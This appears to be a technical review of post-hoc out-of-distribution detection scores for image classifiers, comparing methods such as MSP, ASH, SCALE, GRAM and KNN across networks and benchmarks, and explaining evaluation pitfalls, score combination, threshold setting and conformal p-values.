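On the full ImageNet, ASH has the best result on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but its lead over MSP is much larger on far-OOD images. MSP ranks the OOD image above the ID image in 24.0% of near-OOD pairs, compared with 21.8% for ASH, or about a tenth fewer mistakes. On far-OOD pairs, the share falls from 14.8% to 4.3%, a reduction of more than two thirds. Using the maximum logit alone achieves about 4 points of this 10.5-point improvement, so part of the gain doesn't require a new method.

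The benchmark covers 19 post-hoc methods besides MSP, 18 of which have results on the full ImageNet. Of those 18, 14 beat MSP on far-OOD images there, but only six do on near-OOD images. The near-OOD counts are lower on the smaller datasets, with four of 19 on CIFAR-10 and one of 19 on ImageNet-200. That method is MSP with a calibration temperature, a single number fitted to labelled ID images. It is also the only method that beats MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images for all four training sets, although its lead of 0.06 points on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images is well within the variation between training runs.

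So the claim holds mainly for near-OOD images, but in the ImageNet tests this is partly a result of how the image sets were grouped. The near-OOD sets are those on which existing detectors did badly, and differences between detectors tend to be small when all of them do badly. The CIFAR groups are a fairer check because they are based on image content. On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit is 0.8 points above MSP for near-OOD images, while the relative Mahalanobis distance is 5.2 points above it for far-OOD images (82.92% against 77.76%). On CIFAR-10, however, the best newer score leads MSP by 2.6 points for near-OOD images and 2.8 for far-OOD images, so the size of the lead there hardly depends on how difficult the images are.

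A later score, SCALE, also weakens the claim. Its near-OOD result on the same ResNet-50 is 5.3 points above MSP's, or about a fifth fewer mistakes. On this one network, newer scores now clearly lead in both groups.

The training method can widen, narrow or reverse that lead. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with AugMix, near-OOD AUROC rose to 77.49% for MSP and 82.16% for ASH, so ASH's lead grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points. With RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data, the lead shrank to 1.4 points. On ImageNet-200, MSP led ASH by one point after ordinary training and by almost five after RegMixup.

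### The same scores on 56 networks

Krumpl and colleagues examined this dependence on training more systematically. They collected 56 networks, none designed for OOD detection, with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet) but different training methods. Some were trained to resist adversarial attacks, some were trained on heavily altered images, some started from contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, and some used recent recipes for maximizing accuracy.

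They ran 21 post-hoc scores on each network and re-tuned the settings for each one, because the default settings usually suit an ordinary network. They added two groups to OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets: an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and a group of synthetic images.

Four of the networks show how much the training can matter. The table gives the FPR95 of the maximum logit and of ReAct, with iNaturalist as the OOD data:

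| Training | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

MixUp trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with other techniques, including label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident. If someone chose the most accurate of these networks and added ReAct because of its published results, the detector would accept 89% of the unfamiliar plants. The plain maximum logit would do better but would still perform badly.

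Krumpl and colleagues looked for the cause in the penultimate features. The feature vectors become shorter and less varied from ordinary training through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. The TorchVision 2 network's share of near-zero activations is more than 100 times the ordinary network's. The largest logits also fall within a narrower range, where ID and OOD images overlap more. Once training has changed the uneven activations that ReAct relies on, clipping them no longer removes much that distinguishes ID from OOD images.

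To summarise all 56 networks, they used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its possible sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Group of OOD images | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and score | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Score alone | 7.08% |
| Other combinations | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

"Score alone" measures how much the scores differ after averaging over networks and OOD groups. "Pairing" measures how far a score's performance on a particular network departs from what those averages predict, as ReAct's does on the TorchVision 2 network. Pairing matters about three times as much as the score alone. Its share rises to about a third without the near-OOD images, on which most scores do poorly whatever the network.

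The exact percentages would change with a different collection of networks. More than a dozen of the 56 were adversarially trained, some so heavily that their accuracy fell below 65%, and few people would use such a network as an ordinary classifier. But the reversal between ReAct and the maximum logit doesn't depend on unusual networks, because it occurs with the TorchVision 2 recipe, which is meant to make ordinary classifiers more accurate.

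### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Improving the classifier might matter more than choosing a new score if better classifiers are also better detectors. *Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* (Vaze and colleagues, 2022) raised this possibility. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the paper found a significant correlation between accuracy on the known classes and the ability to reject new ones. However, a 2024 study with two of the same authors reported a negative correlation on large datasets.

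The 56 networks show both patterns. Up to the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, more accurate networks tend to have a higher AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation is −0.08, and over all networks it is 0.04. Averages over the 21 scores and eight test sets show how loose the link is:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strong attack | 56.15% | About 74% |
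| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| A2 recipe from the timm library | 79.86% | 86.74% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Accuracy alone predicts little about how well a network detects out-of-distribution inputs, and how the network reaches that accuracy matters more. MixUp and AugMix give almost the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by 5.6 points. The most accurate network detects out-of-distribution inputs about as badly as one whose accuracy is 25 points lower.

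Krumpl and colleagues report an overall rise followed by a fall. The rise comes mostly from the adversarially trained networks, so it may reflect the damage done by that kind of training rather than a general benefit of accuracy. The correlation for the fall is very weak. They report both this correlation and the overall one, 0.04, as highly significant, but a correlation of 0.04 can be highly significant only with several thousand data points. The test must therefore treat every combination of network, score and test set as a separate observation, although all of them come from the same 56 networks. The large drops after CutMix and TorchVision 2 are more convincing evidence of a fall than the significance test.

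Earlier studies compared networks with different architectures, and Krumpl and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement. A larger or better architecture may learn richer features, which help with both classification and OOD detection. Within one architecture, most of the extra accuracy comes from regularisation, which can remove variation that OOD detection relies on. They also tested four ViT-B transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting OOD images.

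MSP's AUROC correlates with accuracy partly because MSP does 23 points worse on ID images that the network misclassifies than on those it classifies correctly. If accuracy rises by five points and nothing else changes, MSP's AUROC rises by about 1.2 points because there are fewer misclassified images. The same change raises KNN's AUROC by about 0.3 points and doesn't affect GRAM's, because GRAM does equally well on both kinds of image. Studies that rely mainly on MSP will therefore tend to find that higher accuracy helps OOD detection.

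### Average ranks over the 56 networks

Krumpl and colleagues also ranked the 21 scores on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE has the best average, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). A score performing at random would average 11, so SCALE is clearly good, but it typically ranks around fifth on a given network. The paper is inconsistent about second place. One sentence lists NNGuide, ASH and fDBD directly after SCALE, and the next puts GRAM second with an average rank of 6.54. GRAM's confidence interval (5.84 to 7.24) overlaps with SCALE's, so the order at the top is uncertain in any case.

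MSP, its temperature-scaled version and the probability-matching score are among the lower-ranked scores on average, although the temperature-scaled version did best on ImageNet-200's near-OOD images in OpenOOD. The mix of test sets may explain the difference, because only two of the eight behind the average ranks contain near-OOD images. The other six are far-OOD, extreme or synthetic, which is closer to the conditions in which MSP also falls behind in OpenOOD. These scores could therefore rank low on average and still be competitive on new classes that resemble the training classes.

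A score with a good average can also vary widely between networks. SCALE, ASH and ReAct reach their best or nearly their best results on the ordinary ResNet-50 but can be mediocre on other networks. The AUROC of GRAM and fDBD drops much less, by an average of 1.7 and 2.2 points respectively.

### What GRAM and fDBD measure

GRAM, which Sastry and Oore proposed in 2020, starts from the maps that a convolutional layer produces, one per channel. Each map records how strongly its channel responds at each position in the image. GRAM checks which channels respond in the same places:

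1. For every pair of channels in a layer, multiply the two maps position by position and add up the products. The results form the layer's Gram matrix. GRAM also repeats this with the responses raised to higher powers, which gives strong responses more weight.
2. For the training images of each class, record the lowest and highest value of every entry.
3. For a new input, add up how far its entries fall outside the ranges of the predicted class, then combine the layers. A minus sign makes a higher score mean a more familiar input.

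Suppose two channels have responses (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1) at three positions. Their products at each position add up to 4. If the responses are instead (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), the products add up to 0, although each channel has the same average as before. A ResNet averages over positions to get its penultimate features, so a score computed only from those features would be the same in both cases.

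This may be why GRAM does well on digits and synthetic images, which differ from photographs in simple ways that earlier layers detect. It doesn't explain GRAM's poor results in OpenOOD, where its AUROC on the full ImageNet is 61.70% for near-OOD and 79.71% for far-OOD images. In the tests of Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM averages about 90% over four groups of OOD images. Combining OpenOOD's two figures with perfect scores on the other two groups, extreme and synthetic images, would give an average of only 85%.

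The implementation is therefore a likely cause. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified copy of the OpenOOD software because its version of GRAM follows the original code and includes the intermediate layers. They did not run the two versions side by side, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, a programming choice has made one of the more stable scores look worse than it is on a widely used benchmark.

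The other stable score, fDBD, is short for "fast decision boundary based detector". It measures how far the features lie from the boundaries where the prediction would change. For a linear last layer, the distance to the boundary between the predicted class ŷ and class k is

(z_ŷ − zₖ) / ‖w_ŷ − wₖ‖

The detector averages this distance over all the other classes and divides the average by the distance between the features and the mean of all training features. Scaling both distances by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' explanation that fDBD is stable because it depends little on the absolute size of the activations.

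In the two-class example, the ratio is 1 for the typical input, 0.76 for the off-axis one, 0.64 for the weak one and 0.41 for the half-length one. So fDBD separates the first three, which MSP scored equally. It works poorly on the ambiguous input, which lies exactly at the overall mean, where the ratio is 0/0. An input just beside it on the line between the classes gets a ratio of 1, as high as the typical input, because with only two classes the division cancels the low score that an input near the decision boundary would otherwise get.

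### Other networks and other tasks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also compared ranks, but they used convolutional networks trained from scratch, a fine-tuned vision transformer, and smaller training sets such as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used statistical tests to group scores whose ranks did not differ significantly, rather than naming a single winner.

Their main measures, AURC and AUGRC, assess a different ability from AUROC. Both count a wrong answer on a known class as a failure, just like an accepted OOD image, and are based on how many failures remain as the detector accepts more inputs. Suppose it accepts half of all inputs and 10% of those are failures. AURC uses the 10%, the failure rate among accepted inputs, while AUGRC uses 5%, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and failures. Each measure averages its value over all acceptance rates.

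Probability-based scores were the best at finding misclassified images on both the convolutional networks and the transformer, but for more distant OOD images the results depended on the network. NNGuide, fDBD and a score that compares features with typical members of each class did best on the convolutional networks. On the transformer, GradNorm and a score based on reconstructing the features from their principal components were consistently competitive. In OpenOOD, GradNorm was little better than chance on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 54.90% for near-OOD and 57.55% for far-OOD images. GradNorm's performance on one network may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another, although the two comparisons used different measures.

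MSP is harder to beat when a detector must also catch the classifier's own mistakes, which also helps to reconcile some conflicting reports. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a benchmark covering many kinds of failure, in which MSP often beat more complex methods. They also cite a newer medical benchmark, with 14 datasets and 24 post-hoc scores, in which feature-based scores beat probability-based ones in most tests. The medical benchmark measured only the detection of unfamiliar images.

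Even the ranking of the baselines can change outside ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues applied MSP and energy to a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Energy had the higher AUROC when the OOD images were scenes (63.65% against 39.73%), but MSP had the higher AUROC when they were textures (58.35% against 45.30%). Neither would make a useful detector, and the lower AUROC in each comparison is worse than chance.

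### How evaluation can create apparent progress

Many papers report that newer scores clearly improve on the baselines, even though the advantage is uneven. Several common practices make an improvement look larger or more general than it is.

The original evaluations of ODIN and the Mahalanobis score tuned those methods on the same OOD images used for testing. Zhang and colleagues say OpenGAN, which trains a small network to tell real features from generated ones, also used test outliers during development. When they re-tested it on CIFAR-10 with separate tuning images, its AUROC was 53.71% on near-OOD images and 54.61% on far-OOD images. Other details of the re-test may also have contributed to this poor result.

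Tuning on test images can raise a score's measured AUROC even if the settings make no real difference. Suppose a score has 20 equally good settings, and the measured AUROC for each varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of one point. A paper that reports the best of the 20 results will overstate the AUROC by 1.9 points on average. MSP has no settings to tune, so its results aren't inflated in this way. ASH beat MSP by 2.2 points in near-OOD detection on ImageNet, though Zhang and colleagues avoided this particular bias by tuning on other images.

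Developing every score on the same network has a similar effect. Researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work, and for ImageNet they have mostly tried them on the ordinary ResNet-50. The published scores will therefore tend to suit that network's activations, even if nobody tunes a formula deliberately. Krumpl and colleagues draw this conclusion because many scores, including weak ones such as DICE and GradNorm, do best on the ordinary network. They recommend testing every new score on networks trained with a wide range of recipes.

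The choice of test images also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that most OOD sets in the literature belong in their far-OOD group, where newer scores have their largest advantage. Their ImageNet plot shows near-OOD detection improving along with far-OOD detection, but more slowly. They suggest this is partly because researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD images. Some sets, such as the resized LSUN images with their visible artefacts, are easy for reasons unrelated to their content. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier still include that set in their comparison.

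A test set can also be biased against the baseline. ImageNet-O contains images of new classes, selected from ImageNet-21K because a ResNet-50 assigned them to a known class with high confidence, so MSP fails on them by definition for that network. A different score will look better there even if it is no better in general, because the images were not selected for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues leave ImageNet-O out of their benchmark and consider results on it biased. ViM first showed its advantage on four test sets that included ImageNet-O, although mostly with networks other than ResNet-50, which should have reduced the effect.

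### Known classes in the OOD sets

Some supposedly OOD images show a known class. When Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, they inspected samples from the OOD sets then in use for ImageNet and, as Rozumnyi and colleagues report, found ID images in every set. They therefore applied strict rules to NINCO's own images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the known classes.

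Checking that an image shows no ImageNet class is hard because nobody can easily keep 1,000 classes in mind. ReImageNet's annotators marked 474 validation images as showing none. When Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these with more evidence, they confirmed only 205 of the labels. Another 197 images contained an object from one of the classes, and 72 remained unclear.

The effect on the results is easy to calculate if the mislabelled images look like ordinary ID images. At the FPR95 threshold, a detector accepts 95% of them, as it should, but the test counts each one as a mistake. If c is their share of the OOD set and F is the FPR95 on the genuine OOD images, then

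measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · F + c · 95%

If 10% of the test images labelled out-of-distribution are actually in-distribution, a perfect detector has a measured FPR95 of 9.5%. A detector with a true FPR95 of 30% would score 36.5%, and one with a true FPR95 of 10% would score 18.5%, so a threefold improvement looks like a twofold one, and this distortion grows as detectors get better.

The errors can also make a score look like an improvement when it isn't, because the mislabelled images are often unusual. The known object may be small, partly hidden or in the background, which is probably why it was missed. Suppose two detectors reject every genuine OOD image, but one accepts 90% of the mislabelled images and the other accepts 50%. If mislabelled images make up 20% of the OOD test set, the measured FPR95 is 18% for the first detector and 10% for the second. The second appears much better only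 because it rejects more images of known classes. Removing mislabelled images can therefore change the ranking of the scores as well as their values.

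## How should a score be chosen and its threshold set?

A score that does well on one network can do worse than MSP on another, so the choice of score depends first on the network. *TriScore* compares 15 existing scores with its own on four ImageNet networks, using the same near-OOD and far-OOD sets as Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the average of each score's near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC. CADRef, a recent score, measures how far an input's features differ from those of its predicted class, taking the last layer's weights into account.

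| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63% | 87.13% | 79.78% | 81.53% |
| Energy | 82.68% | 92.09% | 70.70% | 77.27% |
| GEN | 83.31% | 92.83% | 83.82% | 84.97% |
| SCALE | 88.94% | 91.08% | 66.97% | 70.66% |
| KNN | 80.64% | 90.33% | 82.46% | 80.49% |
| ViM | 82.38% | 90.24% | 84.93% | 84.22% |
| CADRef | 87.96% | 89.96% | 85.19% | 85.36% |

SCALE beats MSP by 8 points on ResNet-50 but loses to it by 13 on ViT-B. Energy loses to MSP on both transformers. GEN, ViM and CADRef beat MSP on all four networks, though none matches SCALE on ResNet-50.

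Four checks help to narrow the list:

- Run a few hundred ID images through the network and look for negative penultimate features. If there are any, drop ASH and SCALE, but keep ReAct and RAS.
- Find out how the network was trained. If the recipe included MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing, results from an ordinary ResNet-50 are a poor guide. Among networks at least as accurate as that one, Krumpl and colleagues found that SCALE and ReAct got clearly worse as accuracy rose, while GEN and GRAM hardly changed.
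- Count the classes. With two classes, GEN ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. With ten, the CIFAR-10 results favour KNN over ASH and SCALE. With hundreds of similar classes, MSP suffers from splitting its probability between them, so the maximum logit and GEN are worth trying.
- Check whether the training data are available. KNN, ViM and the Mahalanobis scores need them, whereas RAS needs only a few ID images, and MSP, energy, GEN and SCALE can run without any.

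MSP should stay among the candidate scores as a baseline because it takes almost no extra computation. It may also be the best choice if the detector must flag the classifier's mistakes.

### Time, memory and stored features

*TriScore* also reports how long each method took on a CIFAR-10 benchmark with one H100 graphics processor, including any set-up:

| Score | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 19.2 |
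| MSP | 25.6 |
| Energy | 26.9 |
| ODIN | 39.1 |
| SCALE | 40.7 |
| ViM | 46.1 |
| GEN | 84.8 |
| KNN | 380.4 |

The smaller differences in running time probably have little to do with the formulas. MSP took a third longer than the maximum logit, although a softmax over ten classes takes very little computation compared with running the network, and the paper attributes GEN's long time to its implementation. KNN's slowness does come from its method, which compares every input with 50,000 stored vectors. For ImageNet, the stored vectors take up 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes, depending on which of the four networks is used, unless the detector keeps only a small random sample.

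Stored features are also a privacy risk, because each vector comes from a single training image. Suppose a hospital's classifier uses KNN and someone obtains the network and the stored vectors. They can run a patient's scan through the network and look for an exact match, which would reveal that the scan was in the training set. With k = 1, they could learn this from the score without the vectors, because a stored image scores zero. Storing only 1% of the features exposes fewer patients but doesn't protect those whose features are kept. A class mean averages many images, so it reveals much less about any one of them unless the class is very small.

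Scores fitted to the features also need updating when the network changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 scores with 15 ways of training networks to learn CIFAR-100's classes in 5, 10 or 20 batches. The features of these networks change with each update. MSP, the maximum logit, energy and entropy were the most reliable scores, and the Mahalanobis distance did much worse in almost every combination.

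Part of that gap may come from how the benchmark updates the Mahalanobis score. When new classes arrive, it adds their statistics without recomputing the old ones, so the old class means come from an earlier version of the network. Recomputing them would require the old training images, which may no longer be available. Gupta and colleagues call the simple scores the safest default for networks that keep learning. Even with those scores, the threshold needs to be set again after every update.

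### Combining scores

If two scores make different mistakes, combining them can work better than choosing between them. Suppose that a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both ID and OOD inputs, and that the OOD average is 1.5 lower. Its AUROC is then about 86%. Averaging it with a second score that has the same spread gives these results:

| Second score | AUROC of the average |
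|---|---|
| Equally good, with independent variation | 93% |
| Equally good, with a correlation of 0.8 | 87% |
| Uninformative, with independent variation | 77% |

Combining two scores gains almost nothing when they vary together, and adding a useless score makes detection worse. Energy and the maximum logit are therefore a poor pair, because they are nearly equal on most inputs. A logit-based score and a feature-based score are more likely to complement each other.

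The scores also need a common scale. If one varies between 0.9 and 1 and the other between 5 and 15, the second determines nearly the whole sum. Two simple remedies are to subtract each score's mean on held-out ID images and divide by its standard deviation, or to replace each score with its rank among those images. Multiplying raw scores has a similar problem, because the factor with the larger relative spread dominates, as energy does in NNGuide.

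Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combines several methods by multiplication. The ingredients are SCALE, ViM, a clipping method called VRA, and the distance to the nearest class mean. The score also doubles if the class with the nearest mean is the class that the network predicts. On a ViT-B, the two agreed for 90% of ImageNet images but for only 43% of iNaturalist's plants. These are the mean FPR95s, next to the best single method in each comparison:

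| Network and training data | Best single method | Its FPR95 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet | ASH-S | 33.19% | 27.57% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | VRA with energy | 27.14% | 26.14% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ViM | 16.48% | 15.60% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ViM | 38.36% | 28.96% |

The gain is large in two rows and about one point in the other two. On the ViT-B, a single method did better than the combination on three of the four test sets. But the best single method changes from row to row, and ASH-S, the best on BiT, has an FPR95 of 93.76% on the ViT-B. The combination might therefore be more useful than its average gain suggests to someone who can't tell in advance which method suits the network. These figures also come partly from flawed test sets (SUN, Places and the resized LSUN images).

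Rakotoarivony also gives a proof that a product of scores separates ID from OOD data at least as well as its best factor. The proof measures separation as the difference between the average ID and OOD scores. Multiplying any score by 10 makes that difference ten times larger without changing any decisions, and the proof relies on rescaling one factor. The proof therefore doesn't show that AUROC or FPR95 improves, and the table is better evidence.

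The results in *TriScore* are a warning against combining weak scores. It standardises three signals on ID images and averages them:

- the energy score, after subtracting each class's average logit
- an estimate of how far the features would have to move for the top logit to lose its lead over the next few
- how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped

A further step gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the input. On the standard test sets, the three signals have mean AUROCs of 80.8%, 76.8% and 79.0%. Their plain average reaches 82.9% and the weighted version 82.7%, so combining them helped but the weighting didn't. Seven of the 15 existing scores did better than the weighted version, including GEN at 86.2%, and MSP was 0.4 points behind it. The combination needs three runs of the network and three partial backward passes for each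 image.

### Testing the shortlist

The next step is to try the shortlisted scores on new classes that the system might meet. For a bakery's classifier, these could be donuts, pretzels and a competitor's rolls. Tuning should use some of these classes and the comparison should use others, because a score tuned and tested on pretzels may look much better than it will on donuts.

The test should also include photographs of known products under bad lighting, counted as ID if the classifier is supposed to handle them. It helps to look at each new class separately, because a good average can hide a class that the detector nearly always accepts.

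With 400 independently drawn OOD images, the standard error of FPR95 can be as high as 2.5 points. A lead of only a point or two over MSP in such a test is little reason to adopt a complicated score. It is also worth retesting the chosen score on classes that were not used to choose it.

### Setting the threshold

Setting the threshold λ requires only ID images. To accept 95% of ID inputs:

1. Set aside ID images that nobody has used to train the network, fit the score or tune its settings. They are the calibration set.
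2. Compute their scores and sort them.
3. With 1,000 images, set λ to the 50th lowest score, and flag any new input that scores below it.

Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold. The network was fitted to them, so they tend to score higher than new images of the same classes. A threshold based on them would be too high and would flag more than 5% of new ID inputs. The problem is worse with KNN, because each training image is counted among its own neighbours.

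The 5% is an average over all ID inputs. A detector could flag 1% of one class and 30% of another, and Müller and Hein found that wrongly rejected images were concentrated in some classes. The 5% also depends on future ID inputs resembling the calibration images. If a factory replaces its camera, the scores of familiar products may fall, and the detector may flag far more than 5% of them. The procedure also doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector accepts, because it doesn't use any OOD inputs.

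### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and has an FPR95 of 25%:

| | OOD inputs | ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 495 |
| Accepted | 25 | 9,405 |

Only 75 of the 570 alarms are real, or about 13%. The detector is still useful, because the OOD share among accepted inputs falls from 1% to less than 0.3%. But someone who checks every alarm will look at 7.6 inputs for each real one. Using this detector is better than using none only if missing an OOD input is more than 7.6 times as bad as checking an alarm.

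A better score hardly helps at this threshold. Even a perfect one, which flags all 100 OOD inputs, would raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the threshold can help more. If the detector flagged 1% of ID inputs and still caught 50 of the OOD ones, about a third of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 25 more OOD inputs.

The right threshold therefore depends on how common OOD inputs are and how harmful each kind of error is. AUROC and FPR95 depend on neither. If 20% of the inputs were OOD, the original detector would catch 1,500 of them with 400 false alarms, and 79% of its alarms would be real. When nobody knows how common OOD inputs are, a practical alternative is to start from the number of alarms people have time to check.

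### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to turn any score into a number with a known false-alarm rate. With n calibration images x₁ to xₙ, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images with S(xᵢ) ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration images score no higher than the new input, its p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, this rule flags every input that scores below the 50th-lowest calibration score.

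The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new input is ID, it comes from the same source as the n calibration images, so without ties its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the lowest 5% is therefore at most 5%. This holds for any shape of score distribution, but it requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the n + 1 inputs would not change their joint distribution.

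Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but frames from ten videos are not exchangeable with a frame from an eleventh. 10,000 frames from those ten videos may contain little more information than ten independent images. Switching to a new camera also breaks exchangeability. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generative design, points to extensions for covariate shift.

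A p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean the input has a 2% chance of being ID. In the example with 10,000 inputs, 87% of the flagged inputs are ID, even though each would have a p-value of at most 0.05.

The 5% also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas a user normally has just one. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate for a single set when scores have no ties. It is a beta distribution, from which one can calculate the range that contains the actual rate for 95% of calibration sets:

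| Calibration images | Actual false-alarm rate when aiming for 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

For users who need more certainty, the paper raises the p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The detector then gives fewer false alarms but misses more OOD inputs.

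P-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which was 87% in the example. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i · α/m, where α is the highest acceptable share of false alarms.
3. Flag the i inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if no i qualifies.

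All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they aren't independent, which can invalidate some statistical methods. One is Fisher's test, which combines p-values to judge whether a batch contains any OOD input. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher's test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. They prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works on average over calibration sets.

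The procedure needs many calibration images when OOD inputs are rare. For 10,000 inputs and α = 10%, the i-th smallest p-value has to be at most i/100,000. With 1,000 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 100 inputs score below every calibration image, or 200 score below all but one, and so on. With only 100 OOD inputs, it may well flag nothing. With 10,000 calibration images, ten inputs scoring below all of them would be enough for it to flag some.

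None of these methods limits the number of misses. A detector that flags nothing satisfies the guarantee, because it produces no false alarms. A random score would also have valid p-values, and a detector that used it would flag 5% of ID inputs and miss 95% of OOD ones.
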